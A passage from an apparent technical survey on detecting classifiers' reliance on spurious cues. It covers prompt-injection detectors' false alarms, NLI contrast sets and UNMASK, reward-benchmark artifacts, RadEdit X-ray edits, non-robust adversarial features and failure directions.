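A test written from a hypothesis covers only the cues that its designer thought of. A model can pass all of HANS and still rely on negation or sentence length, and passing a test for suspicious words is little evidence of whether it relies on position.

A second experiment by Shire and Kim shows that a good score on hand-written examples can be misleading. They added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data and retrained the detectors. These prompts were written in much the same way as the 600 in the test but did not overlap with them.

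| Detector | Prompts written for the test | Prompts from public collections |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, before | 48.4% | 46.1% |
| DistilBERT, after | 1.2% | 39.0% |
| DeBERTa, before | 48.1% | 31.4% |
| DeBERTa, after | 0.1% | 31.0% |

The problem appeared solved on the benchmark's hand-written prompts, but not on its public prompts. On the public prompts, DeBERTa did not improve at all, and DistilBERT's improvement was smaller and not statistically significant across five training runs. Using 100, 200 or 300 added prompts instead of 419 made no consistent difference to these false alarms.

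Shire and Kim then looked for a cue that might explain the remaining errors. They marked the public prompts that contain an explicit instruction, such as a request to act as some character or to run a script. Before the extra training, DeBERTa had flagged 59.1% of these and 24.7% of the rest. The difference persisted within a single collection (62.7% against 38.3%), so differences between collections don't fully explain it. The form of a request therefore seems to matter as well as its vocabulary. But explicit instructions can't explain the errors on prompts without them, which DeBERTa flagged at about twenty times its false-alarm rate on ordinary harmless prompts.

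## Editing real examples so that only the cue changes

An example written from scratch differs from ordinary data in many ways, so the cue is only one possible reason a classifier gets it wrong. A designer can narrow down the reasons by starting from a real example and changing only the cue. The original serves as the control, and the result is the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two versions. SpuriVerse used paired images for the same purpose, but a generator made each image from scratch.

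The designer can change either the label or the cue. For example, the premise "A dog runs along a beach" contradicts the hypothesis "The dog is not moving", which contains a negation word. Rewriting only the premise, as "A dog lies motionless on a beach", changes the label to entailment and keeps the negation. Rewriting only the hypothesis, as "The dog is lying still", removes the negation, and the pair is still a contradiction.

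| Edit | A sound classifier | A classifier that uses only the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the label, keeps the cue | changes its answer | keeps its answer |
| Removes the cue, keeps the label | keeps its answer | changes its answer |

Removing the cue directly tests whether a classifier relies on it, as long as the edit changes nothing else that matters. Editing the premise so that the correct label changes is a less direct test, because a classifier that keeps its old answer may have used the new premise but misinterpreted it.

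### Edits that change the label

The best-known label-changing edits are contrast sets. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020) defines a contrast set as any sample of inputs within a small distance ε of an example *x*, together with their correct labels. In practice, people who know the task make small edits to test examples that change the correct label.

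Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a classifier labels every example correctly. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its consistency is 81% on sets of two and 59% on sets of five. When the edits change only the premise, a hypothesis-only classifier can be right on half of the individual examples, but its consistency is zero.

*Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2020) introduced counterfactually augmented data, which applies the same kind of edit to training examples. A model that sees the same cue with two different labels is less likely to learn it. Ravuru and Srivastava keep their edited examples out of training, partly because Joshi and He (2022) found that the benefit depends on which kinds of edits people make. They also warn that the edited examples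 can introduce new artifacts.

Writing contrast sets by hand is slow, but language models can now do much of it. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) first searched SNLI for pairs of adjacent words that predict a label. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always in a contradiction. GPT-5 mini then rewrote the premises of such examples to fit a different label and left the hypotheses unchanged. In one example, it moved a scene of two boys jumping on a trampoline indoors, which changed "The boys are outside" from an entailment to a contradiction. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the results, and Román Jaimes kept an edit only if all the checks agreed.

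The test set has 468 such pairs. ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model that scored 89.4% on SNLI after ordinary training, started with a consistency of 63.5%. If its errors on the two examples in a pair were unrelated, that accuracy would give a consistency of about 80%. Further training on a mixture of edited pairs and ordinary examples raised consistency to 81.0% and lowered SNLI accuracy to 88.4%. But the same procedure produced the edited pairs for both training and testing, so some of the gain may be specific to how GPT-5 mini rewrites premises. Shire and Kim's retrained detectors also improved mainly on prompts like those added to their training data.

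### How UNMASK finds and tests a cue

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK procedure removes the cue from MultiNLI examples and keeps the label. It searches for a wider range of cues than Román Jaimes did, because it isn't limited to pairs of adjacent words.

1. GPT-4o receives 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that the task doesn't require. It writes each pattern as a line of computer code that comes out true or false for any example. One rule is true if the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise.
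2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty rules. Dropping duplicates and rules that still fail reduces the 625 proposals to 172.
3. A program sorts the examples by whether the rule is true and whether they have a given label, then applies Fisher's exact test. This test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven if the rule and the label were unrelated. With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 tests, so about 26 unrelated pairs could pass at the 5% level by chance. A standard correction (Benjamini–Hochberg) therefore tightens the cut-off so that false discoveries should make up at most 5% of the accepted associations on average. Each association must then hold up on examples set aside for the purpose. UNMASK ranks the survivors by strength, frequency and precision, and keeps ten.
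4. The target model labels cue-conflict examples, such as entailments that contain a negation word. A rule goes forward if the model predicts the cue's label significantly more often here than when the cue is absent.
5. GPT-4o rewrites real examples to remove the cue and keep the label. The rule itself confirms that the cue has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.
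6. The target model labels both versions. If *y* is the label that the cue points to, the shift is

Δp = p(y | edited) − p(y | original).

If the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 before the edit and 0.82 after it, Δp is −0.08, or −8 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as confirmed if the average drop exceeds three points and is statistically significant at the 1% level. They trained each model three times and confirmed the same cues each time.

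| Cue | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Edited examples | Average Δp (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| More than half of the shorter sentence's words in common | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
| More than 40% of all words in common | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
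| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
| Hypothesis much longer than the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| "Is", "are", "was" or "there" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
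| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

(The shifts appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were under three points for the cues confirmed only on BERT.)

### How far to trust the confirmed cues

The nine cues confirmed on BERT come from only three families: shared words, negative or absolute words, and length. When an example matched several rules, GPT-4o removed all of those cues together, so their separate effects can't be read from the table. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each shift is an upper limit on what a single cue contributes.

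The cue with the highest odds ratio is a weaker counterexample than it appears. Its average shift of −7.4 points is close to that of negation words, which passed. It failed mainly because there were only 27 usable pairs, compared with 421 for negation. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test that small would detect an effect of the size they observed only about a third of the time. They still lean towards the view that neither model uses this cue, but the data are inconclusive. RoBERTa's result for "is" or "are" followed by "no" or "none" is a better example of a strong association without reliance. The odds ratio is 5.39, and the average shift over 78 pairs was indistinguishable from zero.

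All ten cues had passed the screening on cue-conflict examples for both models, including the four that RoBERTa then failed. Some of these disagreements may be due to the small number of edits. But they suggest that extra errors on cue-conflict examples aren't enough to show reliance.

Removing a cue can also make the task harder. The first rule in the table lets an edited pair share at most two distinct words, including words like "a" and "the". A premise about a man playing a guitar might have to entail "Someone performs music". A sound classifier could reasonably be less confident about this than about "A man plays", so the 15-point drop probably overstates reliance on shared words. BERT almost certainly does use them to some extent, though. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained it to discount the confirmed cues, its accuracy on HANS, which targets word overlap, rose from 52.4% to 65.0%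 with the best method.

Other edits leave part of the cue behind. One original premise says that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and its hypothesis denies this because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o rewrote the hypothesis to say that the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". The rule for negation words lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the program counted the negation as removed. If a classifier relies on negation in general, this edit would hardly change its prediction, and the test would underestimate its reliance.

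A reviewer examined 100 edits that had passed the automatic checks and found that 94 kept the correct label, including 45 of the 50 inference pairs. The other five inference pairs were borderline cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely". Even so, a 10% error rate on these pairs matters when the effects are this small. If a sound classifier lowered its probability of contradiction by 30 points on a tenth of the edits, the average drop would be three points, which equals UNMASK's threshold.

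### Sentiment words and insults

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. They expected it to find no reliance on artifacts there, because sentiment words are what the task measures. The rules it proposed were lists of words such as "superb" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of about five. It had enough examples to test five rules on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and confirmed none. The average shifts were under one percentage point.

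The test shows that BERT didn't need the listed words, but it could still be relying on sentiment words in general. An edited review has to express the same opinion with different words, so a classifier that only added up positive and negative words might also pass. The test also used only one trained model.

The results for CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, also complicate the explanation. UNMASK confirmed all ten of its cues for this dataset on both models, and the largest shift on BERT, −66.8 points, came from removing words like "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are surely part of toxicity, just as "superb" is part of praise, so a confirmed cue isn't necessarily an artifact.

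Six of the ten CivilComments rules contain words for groups, such as races and religions. Removing these cues lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 points. This is more troubling, because mentioning a group doesn't make a comment toxic. However, it is hard to remove the group from a racist comment without making it less offensive. The reviewer judged that 49 of the 50 edited comments kept their label, but a comment can become much milder and still count as toxic.

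### Artifacts in preference data

UNMASK's final application involved no target model. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first three steps on the six parts of RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a language model's responses so that training can steer it towards better ones. Each prompt in the benchmark has a chosen response and rejected ones, and the researchers looked for rules that separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

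In the part that tests whether a response stays on topic, responses of more than 300 words tended to be rejected, with an odds ratio of 6.39. In the safety part, responses that used a refusal phrase when asked for personal information tended to be chosen, with an odds ratio of 161. In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7. None of the 95 candidate rules passed for the part that tests whether responses follow precise instructions.

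These findings are about the benchmark, since no reward model scored anything, although Ravuru and Srivastava describe them as recovering known biases of reward models. The pattern in the benchmark can even be the opposite of a reward model's bias. Reward models have a reputation for favouring long answers, and one that did so would lose points in the part of the benchmark where the long answers are the rejected ones. The refusal phrase may not be an artifact, since refusing to reveal personal information is often the right response. To find out whether a particular reward model relies on a feature, someone would have to change that feature in a response and see whether the score changes.

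### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to measure a cue's effect in real examples even when the edits are imperfect. The researchers noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors when it rewrites a text, whatever the instruction. If the original has errors and the edited version doesn't, comparing them measures the effect of the errors as well as that of the cue. They therefore rewrite the text a second time to restore the cue, and compare the two rewritten versions.

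For a response *y* that has the cue, the estimated effect of the cue on the reward *R* is

δ = R(second rewrite, cue restored) − R(first rewrite, cue removed).

For a response without the cue, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The difference δ is again the score of the version with the cue minus the score of the version without it. The final estimate is the average of δ over all responses.

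Reber and colleagues tested the method with a cue that should have no effect, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with one. One of these reviews began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o's first rewrite began "Great to see some of my favorite stars", and its second restored "It was". These are the rewards for that review and for another that started with a consonant and had no added errors.

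| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with typing errors | −7.6 (vowel) | −5.6 (consonant) | −5.6 (vowel) |
| Review without them | −5.2 (consonant) | −5.2 (vowel) | −5.1 (consonant) |

Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives the vowel an effect of −2.0 in the first review and 0 in the second, or −1.0 on average. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0 and −0.1, or −0.05 on average. In the second review, GPT-4o also changed the meaning. Asked only for a different first letter, it turned "My girlfriend" into "An ex-girlfriend", and the second rewrite produced "My ex-girlfriend". The girlfriend is an ex in both rewrites, so this change had little chance to affect the comparison between them.

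The same pattern held across the full data. As Reber and colleagues added more typing errors, the single rewrite and the simple comparison of average rewards both made starting with a vowel look increasingly harmful, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero. They also tested how length affects a DistilBERT sentiment classifier by making long reviews more and more likely to be positive, which shouldn't change how the classifier treats length. The double rewrite gave the same near-zero estimate throughout, while the single rewrite's estimate drifted slightly.

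Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two main assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the cue, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the cue's effect. The first assumption seems doubtful for length. A language model may add examples and explanations when asked to lengthen a response and drop them when asked to shorten it, and changes in opposite directions don't cancel. This matters for one of their conclusions, that the length bias of reward models may come mainly from careless evaluation. Their evidence is that double rewriting gave much smaller effects of length than simple averages did on several leading reward models.

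The second assumption fails if a model uses a cue only in certain kinds of text. For example, a classifier might rely on negation mainly when the rest of a sentence is badly written, and comparing two polished rewrites would not reveal this. A second rewrite would still be a useful addition to UNMASK, which compares each edited example with its original. It is also fairly cheap, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

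### Removing disease from X-rays

In medical images, a cue often comes from the hospital or the treatment, and some combinations of cue and label can be very rare. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In CANDID-PTX, a collection of chest X-rays, only 1% of the images show a drain without a pneumothorax. A classifier can do well on these images by detecting the drain, but then raise a false alarm for a patient who still has a drain after the treatment has worked.

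Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, produced the missing images by editing real ones. They trained a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps, on 487,680 chest X-rays with descriptions. To edit an X-ray, they work out the noise from which the model would reproduce it, then run the steps again with a new description, such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process". Two masks control the result:

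- Inside the *edit mask*, which covers the disease, the new description strongly steers the image.
- Inside the *keep mask*, which covers the drain, the program restores the original after every step.
- Everywhere else, the model may adjust the image to fit, but the description doesn't steer it.

These edits produce cue-conflict examples by changing the label and keeping the cue. For pneumothorax, Pérez-García and colleagues made more than 600 images that showed a drain but no disease. The real test set had only 16 such images, too few for a reliable score. They also edited X-rays to test a COVID-19 classifier trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Removing the signs of COVID-19 from positive images gave them 2,774 negatives that still had the positive source's markings. For each task, they compared the classifier with one that had less opportunity to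 learn the cue.

| Task | Training data | Ordinary test images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | positives and negatives from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | positives and negatives from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | CANDID-PTX | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | another collection, with the disease and drains outlined | 93.7% | 81.7% |

If the edits had left strange marks that confuse any classifier, or had failed to remove the disease, the comparison classifiers in the second and fourth rows should have shown large drops too. The COVID-19 classifier with the nearly perfect test score evidently based most of its decisions on the source of the image.

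The comparison isn't perfect, because every edited image in these two sets is negative, as every prompt in PIDS-Bench is harmless. A classifier that rarely predicts disease therefore has an advantage. The 12-point drop in the last row is also hard to interpret. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute it to some remaining reliance on drains, but faint traces of the disease could have the same effect. Removing the drain and leaving the pneumothorax would be a useful second test, because a classifier that relies on drains should then miss the disease.

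A third set of images tests programs that outline the lungs. The edits add something that should not change the correct outline, such as a pacemaker. The score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. It is given as a percentage, so 100 means a perfect match. Adding a pacemaker lowered the score from 97.4 to 85.0 for a program trained mostly on healthy patients, and from 95.5 to 87.3 for one trained on more varied patients.

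### Unintended changes in edited images

The keep mask is necessary because the diffusion model learned from the same kind of data as the classifiers. Drains and pneumothorax usually occur together in its training images, so a request to remove one tends to remove both. When Pérez-García and colleagues removed a pneumothorax with LANCE, an earlier method that controls edits by text alone, the drain disappeared as well. When they used it to remove signs of COVID-19, the markers that label the left and right sides of the X-ray changed and the contrast fell.

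Such an edit can hide the problem that the test is supposed to find. A classifier that relies on drains will correctly label an image healthy once the drain is gone, and pass the test. An editor without the same bias might make random mistakes, but this editor's mistakes favour the faulty classifier.

Pérez-García and colleagues measured how far the edits moved the edges of the lungs, which should have stayed in place. They added moderate pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) and compared the more robust outlining program's outlines with the originals. The program scored 95.5 on unedited images, 93.9 after their own edits, and 80.1 or less after LANCE's. When they replaced their method of turning an image into noise with an older one, the score after their edits fell to 86.2, so the masks alone don't account for the difference.

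Another method, DiffEdit, uses the text to choose which region to edit. Its regions matched the true area of the pneumothorax poorly, with a Dice score of 18.4, and often included the drain. *RadEdit* therefore needs masks from another source, such as a doctor's annotations, and these can separate the cue from the disease only where the two don't overlap. Pérez-García and colleagues also use a model trained on X-rays and reports to discard edits whose effect on the image doesn't match the change in the text. They note that this model may be biased too, and that it can't detect the kinds of damage that LANCE and DiffEdit cause.

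More recent work on image editing has confirmed the problem and produced better ways to measure it. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) say in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* that control by text alone is often too imprecise for counterfactual reasoning. They describe two checks that need no correct answer for comparison. One is to run the editor without asking for any change and measure how much the image changes anyway. The other is to make an edit, reverse it, and compare the result with the original. Reber and colleagues did something similar to the second check with text. They rewrote responses to change the sentiment, rewrote them again to change it back, and found that the rewards had shifted. Neither check would necessarily catch the missing drain, because an editor that removes the drain along with the disease may also put both back.

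Other methods use the target classifier to steer the edit towards a different answer. This can reveal cues that nobody had named, but Bender and Morik (2026) point out in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* that such edits often change several features at once, or add noise that fools the classifier without changing anything a person would notice. Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2025) found in *DocVCE* that edits to scanned documents often altered the whole page, so they added a step that restores any region whose changes aren't needed for the new answer.

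Bender and Morik train a second classifier to imitate the first, and count an edit as useful only if it changes the predictions of both. In one of their tests, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background is the cue. Three of the existing methods succeeded in 6.5% of cases or fewer, and the best existing method succeeded in 36.0%. Bender and Morik's own method reached 17.5%, but it produced about 64 images a second, while the best one took almost a minute per image. Since the second classifier imitates the first, it probably relies on the same cue. An edit that changed only the background could therefore count as a success, so someone still has to look at the images to see which feature changed.

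## Extracting the features a trained model uses into new data

To write or edit examples, designers must already suspect a cue. They can instead start from a trained model and build new data around whatever features it uses. If people recognize a feature in the new data, they can test it like any other cue. If they don't, they can still train a second model on the data to estimate how well the feature predicts the label. Most of the experiments below therefore produce training sets rather than test sets, and use ordinary test images to measure how well the extracted features predict labels.

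### Useful features that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that tiny changes can fool image classifiers because classifiers use real patterns that people can't see. They define a feature as a function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if, for some ρ > 0,

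E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

In other words, the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the most damaging small change δ that an attacker may make:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose a small colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, each averaging 0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. No single number predicts the label well, but the sign of their average gives the right label 87% of the time. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.04 toward the other class's average, which is a tiny change compared with the random variation, the same rule is wrong 87% of the time.

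### Rebuilding images from a model's features

For their first construction, Ilyas and colleagues needed a model that makes little use of non-robust features. They obtained one by adversarial training, which alters the training images at every step to cause errors. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

Let g(x) be the model's activations in the last layer before its output. For each training image *x*, Ilyas and colleagues picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels to solve

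min over x_r of ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂.

The rebuilt image x_r then received the label of *x*. Since the starting image was unrelated to that label, any feature the robust model doesn't use should no longer predict it, assuming the adjustment leaves those features unchanged. As a control, the researchers also rebuilt the images from the activations of an ordinarily trained model. These images still looked mostly like their random starting images, so their labels appeared wrong.

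The table gives the accuracy of models trained on each set. The last column gives accuracy on test images that an attacker has changed slightly to fool the model being tested.

| Training images | Training method | Original test images | Attacked test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Original | adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Rebuilt from the robust model | ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% |
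| Rebuilt from the ordinary model | ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% |

Changing only the data gave an ordinarily trained model over half of the robust model's accuracy under attack. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the construction in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* and found only limited robustness against a stronger set of attacks.

### Images that all seem mislabelled

The second construction leaves each photograph looking almost the same. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class *t* for each image *x* and solved

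x_adv = argmin L(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε,

where L is an ordinary model's loss, which is low when the model gives class *t* a high probability. They added the result to the training set with the label *t*. For CIFAR-10 they used ε = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that changes each number by about two of the usual 256 brightness levels.

In one version, the target class was random. In the other, it was always the next class in a fixed list, so every image that looked like a cat was labelled "deer", and every image that looked like a bird was labelled "cat". New models trained only on these images had the following accuracies on the original, correctly labelled test photographs. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

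| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The next-class version gives the clearer evidence because it works like the contests between pairs of features in Qwen3-1.7B. During training, an animal's visible shape and the invisible perturbation both predict the assigned label, but on a real photograph of a cat they predict different labels. A model that had learned shapes would label the photograph "deer", while one that had learned the invisible "cat" pattern from images of birds would label it "cat" only if real photographs of cats also contain that pattern.

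The new model gave the correct class for 43.7% of the test photographs and the next class for 16.2%. The invisible patterns must therefore occur in ordinary photographs and predict their classes. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with the robust model instead, the share classified correctly fell to 5.8% and the share assigned to the next class rose to 65.5%. The original experiment also gave 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so the patterns aren't specific to one test set.

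In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) acknowledge a flaw in the random-class version. A perturbation towards "cat" may also make the visible features slightly more cat-like, and if the labels are otherwise random, a model can learn from that correlation. In the next-class version, the visible features point firmly to the wrong class, so such a slight correlation can't explain the result.

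A perturbed photograph with its *original* label is a cue-conflict example with the invisible pattern as the cue, so it tests whether a model relies on a cue that nobody has named. When an attacker made such images separately for each model, with ε = 0.5, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model scored 0.0% and the adversarially trained one scored 70.9%.

### What one model passes on to another

Ilyas and colleagues remark that rebuilding images from a model's activations is a form of distillation, because a new model trained on them acquires the old model's features. Unlike in ordinary knowledge distillation, the features are transferred through the training images alone. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, applied the same idea to the mislabelled images, objecting that the wrong labels come from a trained model and leak information about it, so the perturbations may not be needed.

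Wallace trained a model on CIFAR-10 only briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label all 50,000 training images. He kept the 18,768 images it got wrong, with their wrong labels, and didn't perturb them. A new model trained only on these images scored 49.7% on the original test set. In another experiment, he had a digit classifier label photographs of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A new model trained on the clothing with these labels scored 91.0% on real digits.

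Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is "feature distillation" and is consistent with their hypothesis. They suggest that a mediocre model may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass as a frog. A new model trained on that error learns to associate green with frogs, which helps on real photographs because many frogs do appear against green. They add that their own results hold across different architectures, so the new model can't simply be copying the old one's weights. In their view, the new model could not have learned to classify real images if the old model's features had been useless on them.

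The reply seems right about the next-class experiment. Wallace shows that a model can learn from another's errors without any perturbation, but green backgrounds are visible, and in the next-class images, relying on visible features would give the wrong answer. His objection matters more when the method is used to find artifacts, because it passes on whatever the first model learned, including the shape of a frog, the colour of its background and patterns that nobody can see. A good score for the second model indicates that this mixture predicts labels, but not which parts of it are artifacts.

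### Patterns specific to one model or training method

Some perturbations that fool a model contain nothing another model can use. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made perturbations that fool one classifier *f* but not ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, trained on the same data. He did this by minimizing

L(f, x′, t) + average over *i* of L(f_i, x′, y),

which rewards a change that moves *f* to the target class *t* while the other ten still give the correct class *y*. These perturbations fooled *f* 99.3% of the time but a freshly trained classifier only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for standard perturbations. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with them, the new model scored 2.8% on real photographs, and it gave the next class for 70.8%. It had learned the visible shapes. A later paper, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), calls perturbations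 that don't make use of real features "adversarial bugs".

When Nakkiran trained a model on images with standard perturbations, it chose the correct class 33.2% of the time and the next class 27.3% of the time. With another common limit on the size of the perturbations, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the model relied more on the visible shapes. The results still show that invisible patterns carry information, but whether a model relies on them more than on shapes depends on how the perturbations are made.

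An extracted feature may also be useful only to models similar to the one it came from. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. Engstrom and colleagues accept that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of these features.

Li, Wang and colleagues found that the training method matters too. They extracted robust and non-robust datasets from models trained on labelled images, then trained new models on each, some with labels and some without. They divided each model's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust dataset gave a ratio of 0.645 for training with labels but only 0.141 for a diffusion model trained without them. The robust dataset gave 0.880 and 0.861,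 respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. The result does show that such features aren't equally available to every model, but other training methods may have invisible shortcuts too. A test built from one model's features could therefore miss the features another model uses.

### Learning from plausible counterfactuals

If a mislabelled dataset passes on whatever the first model had learned, it should pass on reliance on backgrounds as well. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, examined this with Waterbirds, whose rarest training images show waterbirds on land. They compared standard perturbations with *plausible counterfactuals*, which change few pixels and make the image resemble the target class. For an image *x* and target class *t*, they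 minimized

‖x′ − x‖₂² + γL(x′, t) − τq(x′, t) + β‖x′ − x‖₀.

The first term keeps the total change small, and the second moves the classifier's output to *t*. The third rewards images that are typical of class *t*, according to an estimated density *q*. The last counts the changed values. The constants γ, τ and β set the balance between the terms.

They then trained new models on the altered images with the target labels, and tested them on the original photographs.

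| Training data | All test images | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| Standard perturbations (limit on total change) | 86.1% | 56.6% |
| Standard perturbations (limit on change per pixel) | 86.0% | 61.7% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.5% | 76.1% |

The standard perturbations seem to have passed on the reliance on backgrounds, since the worst-group score fell while the overall score hardly changed. The counterfactuals raised the worst-group score by 11 points over ordinary training (the paper's text gives 12%). On a second dataset, of big and small dogs, Sadiku and colleagues claim an advantage for the counterfactuals over the other perturbations but not over ordinary training.

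Their explanation is that plausible changes direct the new model towards the bird itself, and maps of the image regions that influence its answers are consistent with this. However, the paper describes the labels as random but defines them so that every one is wrong, and with two classes both can't be true. If all the labels are wrong, a model could learn the opposite association between background and bird, because most images with a land background would be labeled "waterbird". That would help with waterbirds on land, the hardest group, and might cancel out some of the reliance on backgrounds rather than remove it. The new models also started from a pretrained network, so some of what they used may not have come from the altered images.

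### Failure directions

None of these datasets comes with a description of what it contains. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that produces such a description. The method starts from a model's errors, as ImageNet-A and SpuriVerse do, and looks for a pattern they share.

1. Run the target model on labelled images that it didn't train on, and mark each answer right or wrong.
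2. Compute an embedding of each image with CLIP, which places images and captions in the same space.
3. For each class, fit a linear support vector machine, a classifier that finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between two groups. Here the groups are the images the model got right and those it got wrong.
4. Score any embedding *x* as h(x) = w · x + b. The vector *w* is the **failure direction**, and the lowest scores indicate the images most likely to be errors.
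5. Score candidate captions in the same way. If *r* is the embedding of a generic caption, such as "a photo of a cat", and *c* that of a more specific one, the method scores (c − r)/‖c − r‖, which represents only what the specific caption adds. The caption with the lowest score describes the failure.

The boundary's accuracy on held-out images indicates how consistent the errors are. If a simple boundary can't predict the errors, they probably have no single describable cause.

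Jain and colleagues first tested the method on a failure they had created deliberately. They trained a model to tell old faces from young ones, with four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. The model was right for about 90% of old men and young women but only 54% of old women and 57% of young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the method flagged. In a second test, they removed most of one type of image from each of CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes, such as beavers from the aquatic mammals. In 80% of the classes, the caption that the method ranked first out of five named the missing type.

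The second test also shows that a failure direction identifies a group of difficult images without showing why they are difficult. The model did badly on beavers because it was trained on few images of them, not because of a misleading cue, but a failure direction looks the same in either case.

The same uncertainty affects the method's most interesting discovery, which came from a collection of chest X-rays. Among patients without an effusion (fluid around the lungs), 38% of the images were taken from front to back, a position that radiographers use for people too ill to stand. These images made up 55% of the model's errors and 60% of those the method flagged. The figures imply an error rate of about 18% for this position and 9% for the other. Jain and colleagues suggest that the model may treat the position as a sign of illness. But front-to-back images tend to be less clear, which could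 cause errors on its own.

A failure direction can also be used to generate new examples. For CIFAR-10 cats, the method identified white cats on grass as difficult. Jain and colleagues moved the embedding of a generic cat caption slightly towards the difficult side and generated images from the result with a diffusion model. Over all ten classes, the target model did worse on images made this way than on images generated from the unmodified captions. This comparison helps control for general oddities of generated images. A designer could use the images from the modified embeddings as candidates for a stress set, after checking their labels.

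They also generated 100 pictures per class from the difficult captions and retrained the model's last layer on them. On real images that resembled the captions, this improved accuracy more than retraining on generic generated pictures did, but overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%.

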